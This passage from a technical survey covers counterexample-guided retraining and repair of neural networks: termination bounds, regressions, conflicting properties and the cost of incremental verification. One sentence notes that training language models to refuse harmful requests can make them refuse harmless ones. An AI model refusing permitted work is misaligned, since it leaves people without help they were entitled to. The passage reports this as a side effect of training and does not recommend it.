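Distance here means the largest difference in any single input number. A new counterexample has a satisfaction value below zero, while every listed input has a value of at least $d$. The values differ by more than $d$, so the inputs are more than $d/L$ apart. This holds for every pair of counterexamples the loop finds. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that are all this far apart, so the loop must stop.

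With five inputs between 0 and 1, $L = 10$ and $d = 0.01$, the minimum distance between counterexamples is 0.001. If we cut the input set into boxes with sides of 0.001, no box can contain two counterexamples. There are $1000^5$ boxes, so the loop stops after at most about $10^{15}$ rounds. Running that many rounds at one per second would take more than 30 million years.

With the margin of 0.0001 that Boetius and colleagues use in their experiments, the limit rises to $10^{25}$. It could be higher still, because a value of 10 for $L$ may be optimistic. An aircraft network has seven layers of weights, and if each layer can double a difference between two inputs, $L$ could be as high as 128.

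These limits describe the worst case, and actual runs can be much shorter. In the two-ReLU example, $L$ is 1, so a margin of 0.0001 gives a limit of about 10,000 rounds, but the loop stops after 13 repairs. In the early-exit example, with a margin of 0.01, each counterexample must be more than 0.01 above the last, so the loop makes at most 100 repairs whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

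The argument works with any counterexamples, not just the worst ones. They can even come from an attack, as long as a verifier does the final check. The argument also doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

The conditions on retraining are harder to meet. Ordinary training does not limit $L$, and the weights may grow as the list gets longer. A developer can cap the weights, which also caps $L$, but then there may be no network that satisfies the list with the required margin. If the removal step can detect this, the loop still ends, but it reports failure instead of returning a repaired network.

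The margin also weakens the guarantee of the lowest loss. The final network satisfies the property, and no network that keeps a margin of $d$ on the whole input set has a lower loss. A network that satisfies the property with a smaller margin might have a slightly lower loss.

### Counting networks instead of inputs

*Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) proves a similar result for a general version of the loop. It measures the distance between successive solutions, which in our case are networks, instead of between counterexamples.

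Their loop accepts a solution once its worst violation is at most a tolerance $V$. If the loop continues, the current network violates the property by more than $V$ at the new counterexample. All later networks must satisfy the property there. If the satisfaction function changes by at most $G$ per unit of change in the weights, every later network must be more than $V/G$ away from the current one. Weights within a bounded region leave room for only finitely many such networks. For $n$ weights that stay within a distance $R$ of some point, the number of rounds is at most

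$$\left(\frac{2RG}{V} + 1\right)^n.$$

(Mutapcic and Boyd print this without the 2. They describe balls of diameter $V/G$ but calculate their volume as if $V/G$ were the radius.)

For neural networks, this limit is far larger than the one from the margin argument, because its exponent is the number of weights rather than the number of inputs. An aircraft network has five inputs and 13,305 weights. Even if the number in brackets were only 10, the limit would be $10^{13{,}305}$ rounds.

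Mutapcic and Boyd's loop may stop with a violation of up to $V$, whereas the loop with a margin stops only when no violation remains. Developers can get the same result from Mutapcic and Boyd's method by running it on a property that is stricter by $V$, which has the same effect as a margin. Mutapcic and Boyd assume a verifier that finds the exact worst case, but their proof only needs one that returns a counterexample with a violation above $V$ whenever such a counterexample exists.

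The title refers to convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. The proof doesn't use convexity. Mutapcic and Boyd assume it so that a computer can solve each optimisation step exactly, a guarantee that neural network training lacks.

When the steps are exact, Mutapcic and Boyd's experiments are a better guide to what happens than their limit on the number of rounds. They note that the usual number is vastly smaller. One task was to combine the signals of 40 antennas so that the array ignores unwanted directions, even if each antenna is slightly out of place. The loop reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 rounds, and the design was already very good after ten.

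### Checking a finite grid

Another way to get a finite number of rounds is to have the verifier check only a fixed grid of inputs. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) does this for contraction metrics, which are distance measures under which nearby paths of a moving system get closer over time. The verifier requires the condition to hold at every grid point with a margin large enough to cover the inputs between that point and its neighbours. If all points pass, the condition holds everywhere. Otherwise, the verifier returns the failing points to the learner.

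A finite grid can supply only finitely many points, so the loop stops if the learner always satisfies the requirements at every point it has received. Preciado states this condition explicitly. The guarantee holds for an idealised learner, but nothing ensures that the actual optimiser will converge.

However, the verifier may reject a correct metric. If the metric satisfies the condition by less than the required margin, some grid points can fail. A finer grid needs a smaller margin but has more points. By Preciado's formula, five inputs between 0 and 1 with a slope limit of 10 and a true margin of 0.01 need about 1,120 points along each input, or nearly $2 \times 10^{15}$ in total. This is about the same as the limit from the margin argument, but a grid verifier has to check all these points to certify a single candidate, while the margin loop would need that many rounds only in the worst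 case.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a grid to avoid the loop. It updates a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, after someone declares a new region unsafe. The method changes only the certificate's last layer, so the output is linear in the weights being changed and every grid point gives a linear constraint. A standard solver can handle all the constraints in one step.

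### Cutting away the bad candidates

The strongest practical guarantees that the loop will stop come from problems in which each counterexample rules out a large share of the remaining candidates. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses this idea to prove that a system returns to rest. The method searches for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves.

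Their candidates are sums of fixed terms with adjustable weights, such as $\theta_1 x_1^2 + \theta_2 x_1 x_2 + \theta_3 x_2^2$ for a system described by two numbers. The terms can be complicated functions of the state, but the weights only multiply them, so at any given state the conditions on the function are linear in the weights.

Each condition restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane. The weights that satisfy every condition form a convex set, so any point on the line segment between two valid candidates is also valid. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the new condition excludes the current candidate and everything else on that side of the hyperplane, but no valid candidates.

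How much a cut removes depends on where the candidate was. If the learner picked candidates near the edge, each cut might remove only a sliver. Hsieh and colleagues therefore choose a point near the middle, the analytic centre, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the distances to all the cuts. A known theorem then limits the number of rounds. Suppose there are $d$ weights, each within a range of length 1, and the valid set is large enough to contain a ball of radius $\gamma$. The method finds a valid candidate by the time the number of rounds $k$ satisfies

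$$\frac{\gamma^2}{d} \ge \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + 2d \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{k+1}{8d^2}\right)}{2d + k + 1}.$$

For three weights and $\gamma = 0.1$, this gives about 8,800 rounds. That is still pessimistic, since none of the reported runs needed more than seven candidates.

The algorithm can stop without succeeding. It may report that no candidate fits the data, or that the valid set is too small to contain the ball. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the system's equations are unknown, so the verifier has to work from samples, and the algorithm may also stop with a candidate that it can neither prove nor refute. This happened with an inverted pendulum, although a separate check using the equations showed that the candidate was correct.

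The cutting argument fails for neural networks because their valid weights do not form a convex set. Take the network $y = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$ and require $y$ to be at least $|x|/2$. The weights $(1, -1)$ give $y = |x|$, which is valid. Swapping the two neurons gives the weights $(-1, 1)$ and the same function. But the average of these weights is $(0, 0)$, which is invalid because the network then always outputs zero.

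If the learner proposes $(0, 0)$, the verifier correctly rejects it. But any straight cut through that point either excludes one of the two valid networks or passes through it. The counterexample rules out this candidate but doesn't show which way to look for a better one. Larger networks have many more neurons to swap, so their valid weights lie in many separate places.

Hsieh and colleagues' overview of related methods fits this explanation. The loops with a termination proof all search a convex set of candidates. FOSSIL and the method of Chang and colleagues, which train neural networks as Lyapunov functions, have no such proof.

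Developers can recover the guarantee by retraining only the last layer, as in the barrier-certificate method. If the satisfaction function is also linear, the valid last-layer weights form a convex set, and the cutting argument applies. However, the fixed earlier layers may not allow any solution.

Kresse and colleagues guarantee that their repair procedure stops by making the number of candidate controllers finite. Each controller divides the possible situations into finitely many cells and chooses one action for each. The procedure considers only finitely many actions and a limited number of time steps. They prove that it always stops with either a controller that passes verification or the answer "unknown". They assume that a solver finds a way to combine the individual repairs whenever there is one. If the procedure tries every action, it also finds a safe controller whenever there is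 one that the verifier could certify, but this search takes too long when there are many possible actions.

In principle, the same reasoning covers any network that a computer can store. Each weight has a limited number of digits, so there are finitely many networks, and every counterexample rules out at least the current one. But an aircraft network with 8-bit weights has about $10^{32{,}000}$ possible weight settings.

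## What happens when retraining breaks a property that already held?

If the verifier checks the broken property again, the loop finds the new failure and carries on. Otherwise the developers may release a network that has lost a property they once proved. The termination proofs don't rule this out, because they only require retraining to fix the inputs on the list.

Regressions happen because all properties depend on the same weights. Suppose a small training step changes the weights to lower the output at an input $x$. Its effect on the output at another input $x'$ is proportional to

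$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This multiplies each weight's influence at $x$ by its influence at $x'$ and adds up the results. For the line $y = ax + b$, the sum is $xx' + 1$. With $x = 2$, it is 5 at $x' = 2$, 3 at $x' = 1$ and 1 at $x' = 0$. So a step that lowers the output at 2 by 0.5 also lowers it by 0.3 at 1 and by 0.1 at 0. Similarly, training language models to refuse harmful requests can make them refuse harmless ones.

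### A loop that goes round in circles

The straight-line example required $y$ to be at most 1.5 for $x$ from 0 to 2. We now also require $y$ to be at least 0.9 for $x$ from 1 to 2.

The original fit, $y = x$, satisfies the lower limit but breaks the upper one at $x = 2$. The repair, $y = 0.7x + 0.1$, fixes that input but gives 0.8 at $x = 1$, which breaks the lower limit. If the loop uses only the latest counterexample, the next round fits the best line that reaches 0.9 at $x = 1$. That line is $y = x$, which has zero loss, so the upper limit fails again. The loop then alternates between the two lines forever, even though the loss in every round includes the ordinary training data.

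If the loop keeps both counterexamples, retraining has to satisfy both $2a + b \le 1.5$ and $a + b \ge 0.9$. The best line is then $y = 0.6x + 0.3$, which stays within both limits everywhere. Its loss is 0.10, twice the loss with the upper limit alone.

*SpecRepair*, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe it, retrains on the original data and the counterexamples from its latest search, rather than all those found so far. It could therefore also break and repair the same properties repeatedly, although its final verification would still prevent a false guarantee.

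Keeping counterexamples could not have prevented the first regression. The lower limit held at the start, so the list contained no counterexample to it when the repair broke it.

A retained counterexample also protects only one input. Suppose the verifier had returned $x = 1.1$ instead of $x = 1$. The best line would then be $y = \frac{2}{3}x + \frac{1}{6}$, which gives 0.9 at 1.1 but only 0.83 at 1. It would still violate the lower limit for every $x$ from 1 up to, but not including, 1.1. In a network with the margin of 0.0001 and the slope limit of 10 from the termination argument, only inputs within 0.00001 of a retained counterexample are certain to be safe.

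Developers have several other defences, and they guarantee different things:

| Defence | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Keep all past counterexamples | Allowed outputs at those inputs, if the removal step succeeds |
| Rehearse old data | Nothing, though old behaviour usually survives better |
| Limit changes to the weights | Nothing, unless someone proves that the limit is small enough |
| Roll back to the previous network | Everything proved about that network, but the failure that prompted the repair returns |
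| Verify every property again | Every property that passes holds, but a property that fails still needs repair |

### Rehearsing old behaviour

When a network learns a new task, it can lose almost all of its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, measured how many proved properties survive this kind of retraining.

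The experiments started with 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that satisfied a property forbidding "clear of conflict" in certain encounters. The new training data came from the input set of another property, which requires the opposite advice. A digit-recognition network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and a photograph network learned five kinds of object and then five others. These two networks had 25 properties each, which required that tiny changes to a given image not change the answer. The last network predicted people's income and had ten fairness properties.

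| Networks | Proved before | Plain retraining | With 20% of the old data | With samples from each property | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 42 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The samples were five or ten random inputs from each property's input set, labelled with the old network's outputs. On the photographs, 250 samples protected the properties far better than about 5,000 old training images did. Pham and Sun attribute this to the old images rarely falling inside the properties' input sets. Unlike a list of counterexamples, such samples can protect a property that has never failed.

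The full method stores a certificate for each property, made up of bounds on the value of every neuron. Training penalises values that fall outside these bounds. Afterwards, the tool checks whether the bounds still hold, and runs the verifier again if they don't. If verification also fails, the tool changes the constants added in the last layer until the property holds. Only one aircraft network needed this last step, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

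The verifier in these experiments is incomplete, so a property it could no longer prove may still have held. This may partly explain why some properties came back in later rounds. When Pham and Sun taught a digit network two new digits at a time while rehearsing old data, the network had 22 of its 25 properties after the first retraining and all 25 after the fourth. A photograph network trained the same way fell to 15, rose to 17 and ended with 8.

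Protecting the properties can reduce accuracy. After four retrainings, the photograph network had 45.8% accuracy with old data alone and 33.8% with the full method added, though with the full method it kept all 25 properties.

A set of properties may cover little of what a network has learned. In the digit network, the full method preserved all 25 properties through four retrainings without old data, but those properties concerned only images of 0 and 1. At the end, the network recognised 64% of the zeros, 78% of the ones, over 95% of the newly learned eights and nines, and none of the digits from 2 to 7.

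### Keeping the weights close to their old values

Small changes to the weights should cause only small changes in the outputs. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found some support for this on five aircraft networks, where random changes of up to 5% to the weights never changed the verifier's answer on any property. A repair can do more damage than random changes of the same size because it moves the weights in the direction that affects the outputs most.

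The paper then tested a limit on weight changes in real repairs. The goal was to fix $\phi_2$, the property about distant, slow intruders, without breaking three other safety properties. The tests also included ten robustness properties, which require the advice to stay the same near a given input. The new method modified ART, which trains on certified bounds, by keeping every weight within 1%, 3% or 5% of its old value. The paper compared this method with ordinary ART, CARE and PRDNN. CARE looks for the neurons that cause a failure and searches for better weights. PRDNN, introduced in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), calculates the smallest weight change that fixes chosen inputs.

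| Method | Networks in which $\phi_2$ held afterwards | Of these, networks in which the other three also held | Robustness properties that held, all five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 of 5 | 0 | 60–90% |
| PRDNN | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0% |
| ART | 5 of 5 | 5 | 60–70% |
| ART, 1% limit | 0 of 5 | – | 70% |
| ART, 3% limit | 2 of 5 | 2 | 70–80% |
| ART, 5% limit | 3 of 5 | 3 | 70–80% |

The limit prevented more repairs than regressions. Ordinary ART repaired every network, and the other three safety properties still held in all of them. On the three networks that ART also repaired with the 5% limit, two more of the 30 robustness properties held with the limit than without it. The paper doesn't report robustness before the repairs, but only 70% of the robustness properties held even with the 1% limit, so some had probably failed from the start.

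PRDNN's result suggests that small weight changes can cause large changes in behaviour. PRDNN minimises the weight change, yet none of the robustness properties held afterwards. One likely reason is that the output of its repaired networks can jump suddenly.

Other tools avoid changing the shared weights. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a local patch for each faulty region and proves that later patches don't make a correct region incorrect. nRepair, which *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) introduced, repairs only the parts of the input space that contain failures, but it doesn't limit how much the behaviour may change within them. This could explain why nRepair changed the aircraft networks so much more than *SpecRepair* did.

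### Using the training history

A network also forgets things during ordinary training. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, use this to decide which weights are safe to change. Their tool compares the finished network with its version one training pass earlier and sorts images into two groups. "Regressed" images were right before and are wrong now, while "improved" images went from wrong to right. The tool then selects weights that

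- changed a lot between the two versions,
- strongly affect the output on regressed images, and
- don't strongly affect the output on improved images.

A search procedure changes only these weights. It tests 200 candidate settings per round for up to 100 rounds and favours those that fix errors without breaking correct answers.

Tokui and colleagues tested the tool on image classifiers without formal properties. In one experiment, they tried to stop classifiers from mistaking cats for dogs in photographs (CIFAR-10) or shirts for T-shirts in pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). In the table, "Fixed" is the share of misclassified cats or shirts that were classified correctly afterward. "Broken" is the share of all previously correct test images that were misclassified afterward.

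| Images and network | *NeuRecover*: fixed | *NeuRecover*: broken | Retraining: fixed | Retraining: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 layers | 12.4% | 1.8% | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| Photographs, VGG19 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Clothes, 8 layers | 8.2% | 0.5% | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Clothes, VGG16 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| Clothes, VGG19 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

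*NeuRecover* broke much less than retraining did, but it also fixed less in every case. Fixing less doesn't fully explain the difference, because *NeuRecover* also broke fewer images per fix in all six rows. The percentages in the first row correspond to about 56 cat images fixed and 131 images broken for *NeuRecover*, or 2.3 broken per fix, and about 161 fixed and 945 broken for retraining, or 5.9 per fix. Even *NeuRecover* broke at least two images for every targeted error it fixed.

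Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In the same row, retraining lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, because roughly 900 other images went from wrong to right. Tokui and colleagues call this shuffling, and point out that engineers who have already reviewed a network's failures would have to start again.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining, which started from the initial state each time. A repair loop usually continues from the current weights, which should disturb the network less. When the goal was to fix any errors, retraining raised accuracy in all nine combinations of network and dataset, while *NeuRecover* raised it in two but broke fewer images in six of the nine.

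### Side effects of sixteen repair methods

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 16 methods on five image datasets, with each run repeated three times. On average, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network introduced new errors on 1.94% of test images, compared with 1.72% for methods that adjust selected neurons and 0.94% for those that repair single layers or add patches. Whole-network methods also fixed the most existing errors, 14.82% on average, compared with 7.32% for neuron methods and 5.99% for layer methods.

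Methods that fixed more errors usually introduced more too. Editable Training fixed 36.49% of the errors but made 12.39% of the test images newly wrong. New errors were this common only on a dataset where the original network was wrong about a third of the time, so the fixes and new errors almost cancelled out and accuracy stayed at about 65.5%. GenMuNN introduced no new errors but fixed none on four of the five datasets. In only 11 of 63 cases did a method fix more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy.

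HUDD is the method closest to a counterexample loop, since it groups failures by likely cause and retrains on new examples similar to typical failures. It had some of the best accuracy results, but the networks it retrained became easier to attack in every test. You et al. suspect that it fits the few failing examples too closely. No method was among the best on every measure.

Developers could reduce the side effects of retraining by running the old and new networks together and combining their answers. But a proof about the repaired network doesn't cover the combination, which is a problem for developers who need a proof.

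Tools also differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers resist adversarial attacks while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. APRNN, which calculates repairs that are guaranteed for the inputs it is given, reduced accuracy by up to 33.98% on the same task. Sun and colleagues also removed hidden triggers and unfair treatment, but in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether one repair would undo another.

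Few results exist on repairing several formal properties together. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues included one such task, with five properties on a single aircraft network, and none of the three tools they list solved it. *SpecRepair* repaired $\phi_2$ alone on that network but timed out on $\phi_8$ alone, so the difficulty may come from $\phi_8$ rather than from combining the properties.

### Rolling back and checking everything again

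A developer can reject any repair that breaks a proved property and return to the previous network. In the straight-line example, this means rejecting $y = 0.7x + 0.1$ and going back to $y = x$. Rolling back alone would lead the loop to produce the same line again, so it must first add $x = 1$ to its list of counterexamples. The next attempt then gives $y = 0.6x + 0.3$ and succeeds. Rejecting every such repair can be too strict, because further retraining of a network that temporarily loses a property may produce one that satisfies them all.

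To show that the old properties still hold after retraining, the verifier has to check all of them again on the same final weights. If one version is proven to satisfy the upper limit and the next version the lower limit, neither is guaranteed to satisfy both. The same applies to parts of a single property. In CT-BaB, the method for neural controllers, regions that have passed can fail again after more training. Verifying everything in every round takes a lot of computation, but a loop can test old counterexamples first and reuse parts of earlier proofs.

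### When the properties conflict

Sometimes no repair can succeed because the properties contradict each other. If one property requires $y$ to be at most 1.5 and another requires it to be at least 1.6 on some of the same inputs, no network of any size can satisfy both. A developer can find such a contradiction before training by checking whether the properties allow a common output where their input sets overlap. If the limits are linear, standard software can do this check quickly.

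Checking properties in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose that, for the same encounters, one property requires weak left to score below weak right, another requires weak right to score below strong left, and a third requires strong left to score below weak left. A network can satisfy any two of these properties, but not all three.

A specification can also be consistent but too demanding for the chosen network. Add to the straight-line example the rule that $y$ may be at most 0.2 at $x = 0$. The list then requires

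$$b \le 0.2, \qquad a + b \ge 0.9, \qquad 2a + b \le 1.5.$$

Doubling the middle condition and subtracting the last gives $b \ge 0.3$, so no line satisfies all three properties. With one added ReLU, the function $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ rises to 1 and then stays flat, which satisfies all three and fits both training points exactly.

An exact solver can detect this from the list alone. If no weights satisfy the listed constraints, none satisfy the full specification, which includes them. The solver can then search for a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that becomes solvable if any one is removed. The three conditions above form such a set.

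*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses minimal conflicts to correct constraints that a language model has written for a logic solver. The system shows the model the conflicting constraints, and the model can either correct one that misstates the problem or leave them all unchanged and report that the problem has no solution. The system allows up to three attempts. Developers of a repair loop could also use minimal conflicts to decide whether to change a property or the network.

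Proving that there is a conflict is much harder for neural networks, because a solver must rule out every setting of the weights, and checking even one setting is a verification problem, as Boetius and colleagues point out. Gradient-based training can't rule out every setting, so when it fails to fix the whole list, a suitable network may still exist.

Penalty weights that keep doubling, or two properties that alternately fail, are signs that the constraints may conflict. The developers can then drop one constraint at a time and retrain from several starting points. If training succeeds only without a particular constraint, that constraint is probably part of a conflict, and a larger network is worth trying before changing the specification. Pham and Sun advise training a new network from scratch when accuracy falls too low or the certificates can't be restored.

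The loop needs a limit on the number of rounds and an accurate way to report failure. The algorithm in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) keeps a list of the properties it hasn't fixed yet. It returns the network with a guarantee if the list is empty before it reaches the limit, and without a guarantee otherwise.

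## What does each round of verification cost, and how large can the network be?

A round of verification takes seconds for an aircraft network but can take weeks for a photograph classifier with thousands of properties to check. Current verifiers handle some networks with millions of weights, usually when each property covers a small set of inputs. Most networks in published retraining loops are much smaller, and language models are far larger.

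### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input the verifier is considering, and unstable otherwise. Only an unstable ReLU can double the number of cases an exact verifier has to examine. The radar network has one unstable ReLU and therefore two cases. If all 300 ReLUs in an aircraft network were unstable, there would be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

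Most of these combinations can't occur when the network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, count the pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ ReLUs each, there are at most about $n^{hd}$ pieces. For an aircraft network this bound is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$, which is far below $10^{90}$ combinations but still far too many to check one by one. Each extra input multiplies the bound by $n^h$.

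No known method avoids this growth in every case, because verification is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a verification problem. For example, 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". A ReLU network can represent this as follows:

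1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. For each condition, add a term that is 1 if the condition fails. For the condition above, this is $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$.
3. For each variable, add $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.
4. Output the sum of all the terms, and require it to be above zero.

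When a network is built from a 3-SAT problem, its only counterexamples are inputs that satisfy every condition. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known method does. This difficulty concerns the hardest cases as problems grow. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables, and according to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them.

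Froese and colleagues also argued that checking the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The conjecture is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The argument therefore no longer establishes a lower bound for verification, although the refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier.

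NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it. The refutation also doesn't show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast solution (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). That question is still open. So far, the new algorithms have no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

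### Why retraining multiplies the cost

A proof by branch and bound consists of a certified bound for each case, which the verifier computes from the network's weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the old bounds don't apply to the retrained network. The list of cases can also change. In the radar network, the first ReLU's input, $p_1$, has a minimum of 0.25. If retraining lowered $p_1$ by 0.3, its minimum would be −0.05, the ReLU would become unstable, and there would be up to four cases instead of two.

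Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, ran a CEGIS loop that produced 680 verification problems while training a stability certificate for a simulated spacecraft. The verifier solved 189 of them on the first attempt, within five seconds. The other 491 took 84 seconds on average, or about 11.5 hours in total.

Image classifiers can have thousands of properties to verify, one for each test image. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. On one network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, it ran out of time on 1,433 images. Checking those images alone one after another would take more than 16 days, and a loop that verified everything after each retraining would need a similar amount of time per round.

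Running an attack or testing old counterexamples first avoids many calls to the verifier. Training can also make the final verification easier, as CT-BaB does for neural controllers.

### What can the verifier reuse?

Incremental verification reuses work from an earlier check. Some of this work remains valid after retraining and some does not:

| What the verifier keeps | Can it use this after retraining? |
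|---|---|
| The tree of splits | Yes, if it computes the bounds again |
| Learned conflicts | No, unless it proves them again |
| Safe ranges at a middle layer | Only if the later layers are unchanged, or it proves the ranges again |

The tree of splits records which ReLUs or input ranges the verifier divided, and in what order. The verifier can safely reuse the tree on the retrained network because each ReLU is still either on or off, whatever the weights are. If the old splits suit the new network badly, verification takes longer but doesn't give a wrong answer.

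*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that uses the old tree to estimate which parts of the problem are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. One version always picks the most promising part, while another also tries less promising ones in case the old tree is misleading.

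In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 networks that classify digits or photographs, Olive was faster than both ordinary verifiers and earlier incremental ones. On properties that held, it did about as well as Ivan, an earlier tool that also reuses the search tree. Its advantage was clearest on problems that had a counterexample. This suits a retraining loop, where every round except the last ends with a counterexample. The method assumes the old and new networks are similar, so it should help more after a small repair than after training from new random weights.

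A learned conflict is a combination of on and off states that the verifier has ruled out. The radar network has no counterexamples when the second ReLU is off, because $y_2 - y_1$ is then $-0.5p_1$, which is always negative. The verifier can record this and skip the case next time. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that such a conflict stays valid for a new problem on the same network if the new input set and the new set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones.

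Retraining breaks the first condition. Suppose it lowered the first ReLU's weight in $y_1$ from 1 to 0.4. With the second ReLU off, $y_2 - y_1$ would be $0.1p_1$, which is positive, so every input in that case would be a counterexample. A verifier that relied on the old conflict would miss them all.

Reusing conflicts can still save time within a single round. In the spacecraft loop, Elsaleh and colleagues cut a problem's input range in half whenever the verifier ran out of time, and reused the conflicts found so far in both halves. This reduced the average time on the 491 harder problems from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up, and saved about five and a half hours over the whole loop. It also solved two problems on which the ordinary verifier had timed out after 20 minutes.

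The speed-up was smaller, 1.35 times, when searching for the largest change to a digit image that leaves the network's answer the same. Each search checks several sizes of change, and conflicts found for a larger size remain valid for a smaller one, so the verifier can reuse them. With reuse, it finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160, so most were still too hard.

### When sharing proofs doesn't help

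The third kind of reuse relies on ranges of values in the middle of the network. The verifier proves once that if the values after, say, the second layer stay within certain ranges, the final answer is correct. Researchers call these ranges a template. For the next problem, the verifier only has to compute bounds through the second layer. If the bounds at that layer fit inside the template, the proof is finished.

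Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the benefit. If a fraction $\rho$ of the problems fit a template after layer $k$ of a network with $L$ layers, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}},$$

where $c$ is the cost of making and checking templates, as a share of ordinary verification time. With seven layers, a template after the second and 80% of problems fitting, the speed-up would be 2.3 if templates cost nothing. If no problems fit, the verifier pays $c$ for nothing.

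Unstable ReLUs limit how many problems one template can cover. Any ReLU that is unstable in a problem is also unstable in a template that contains that problem's ranges. If the problems have different unstable ReLUs, a template that covers them all has so many unstable ReLUs that its bounds are too loose to prove anything. A template placed after a late layer usually covers more problems, but it saves little work because few layers remain after it.

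Das and colleagues tested this on networks for digits and photographs, using 750,000 problems per network about changing a few pixels. With the layers that earlier research had recommended, verification ranged from 1.91 times as fast to 14% slower. Networks with certified training usually benefited most. On a photograph network with ordinary training, no problems fitted the templates.

FastCert tries 200 sample problems per image, then decides which layers to use for templates, or whether to use templates at all. On one digit network with adversarial training, the recommended layers matched only 0.5% of problems and slowed verification by 9%. FastCert chose other layers, which matched 89% and made verification 1.17 times as fast. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the older strategy. Where templates were useless, the time lost was only 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the older strategy.

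All these problems concerned a fixed network. After retraining, a template's proof remains valid only if the layers after the template are unchanged. Ordinary retraining changes all layers, so the verifier would have to prove each template again before using it. Freezing the early layers, as *Ouroboros* sometimes does, keeps old bounds on those layers valid, but templates after them must still be proved again.

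### Which networks current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition is the best recent measure of what verifiers can do. The people who submitted each group of problems set its time limits, which could total at most six hours for most groups. Most tools ran on a cloud computer with one 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The table shows the winner's results on some groups and gives the average time limit where only the total is known.

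| Network | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability certificate | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | about 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
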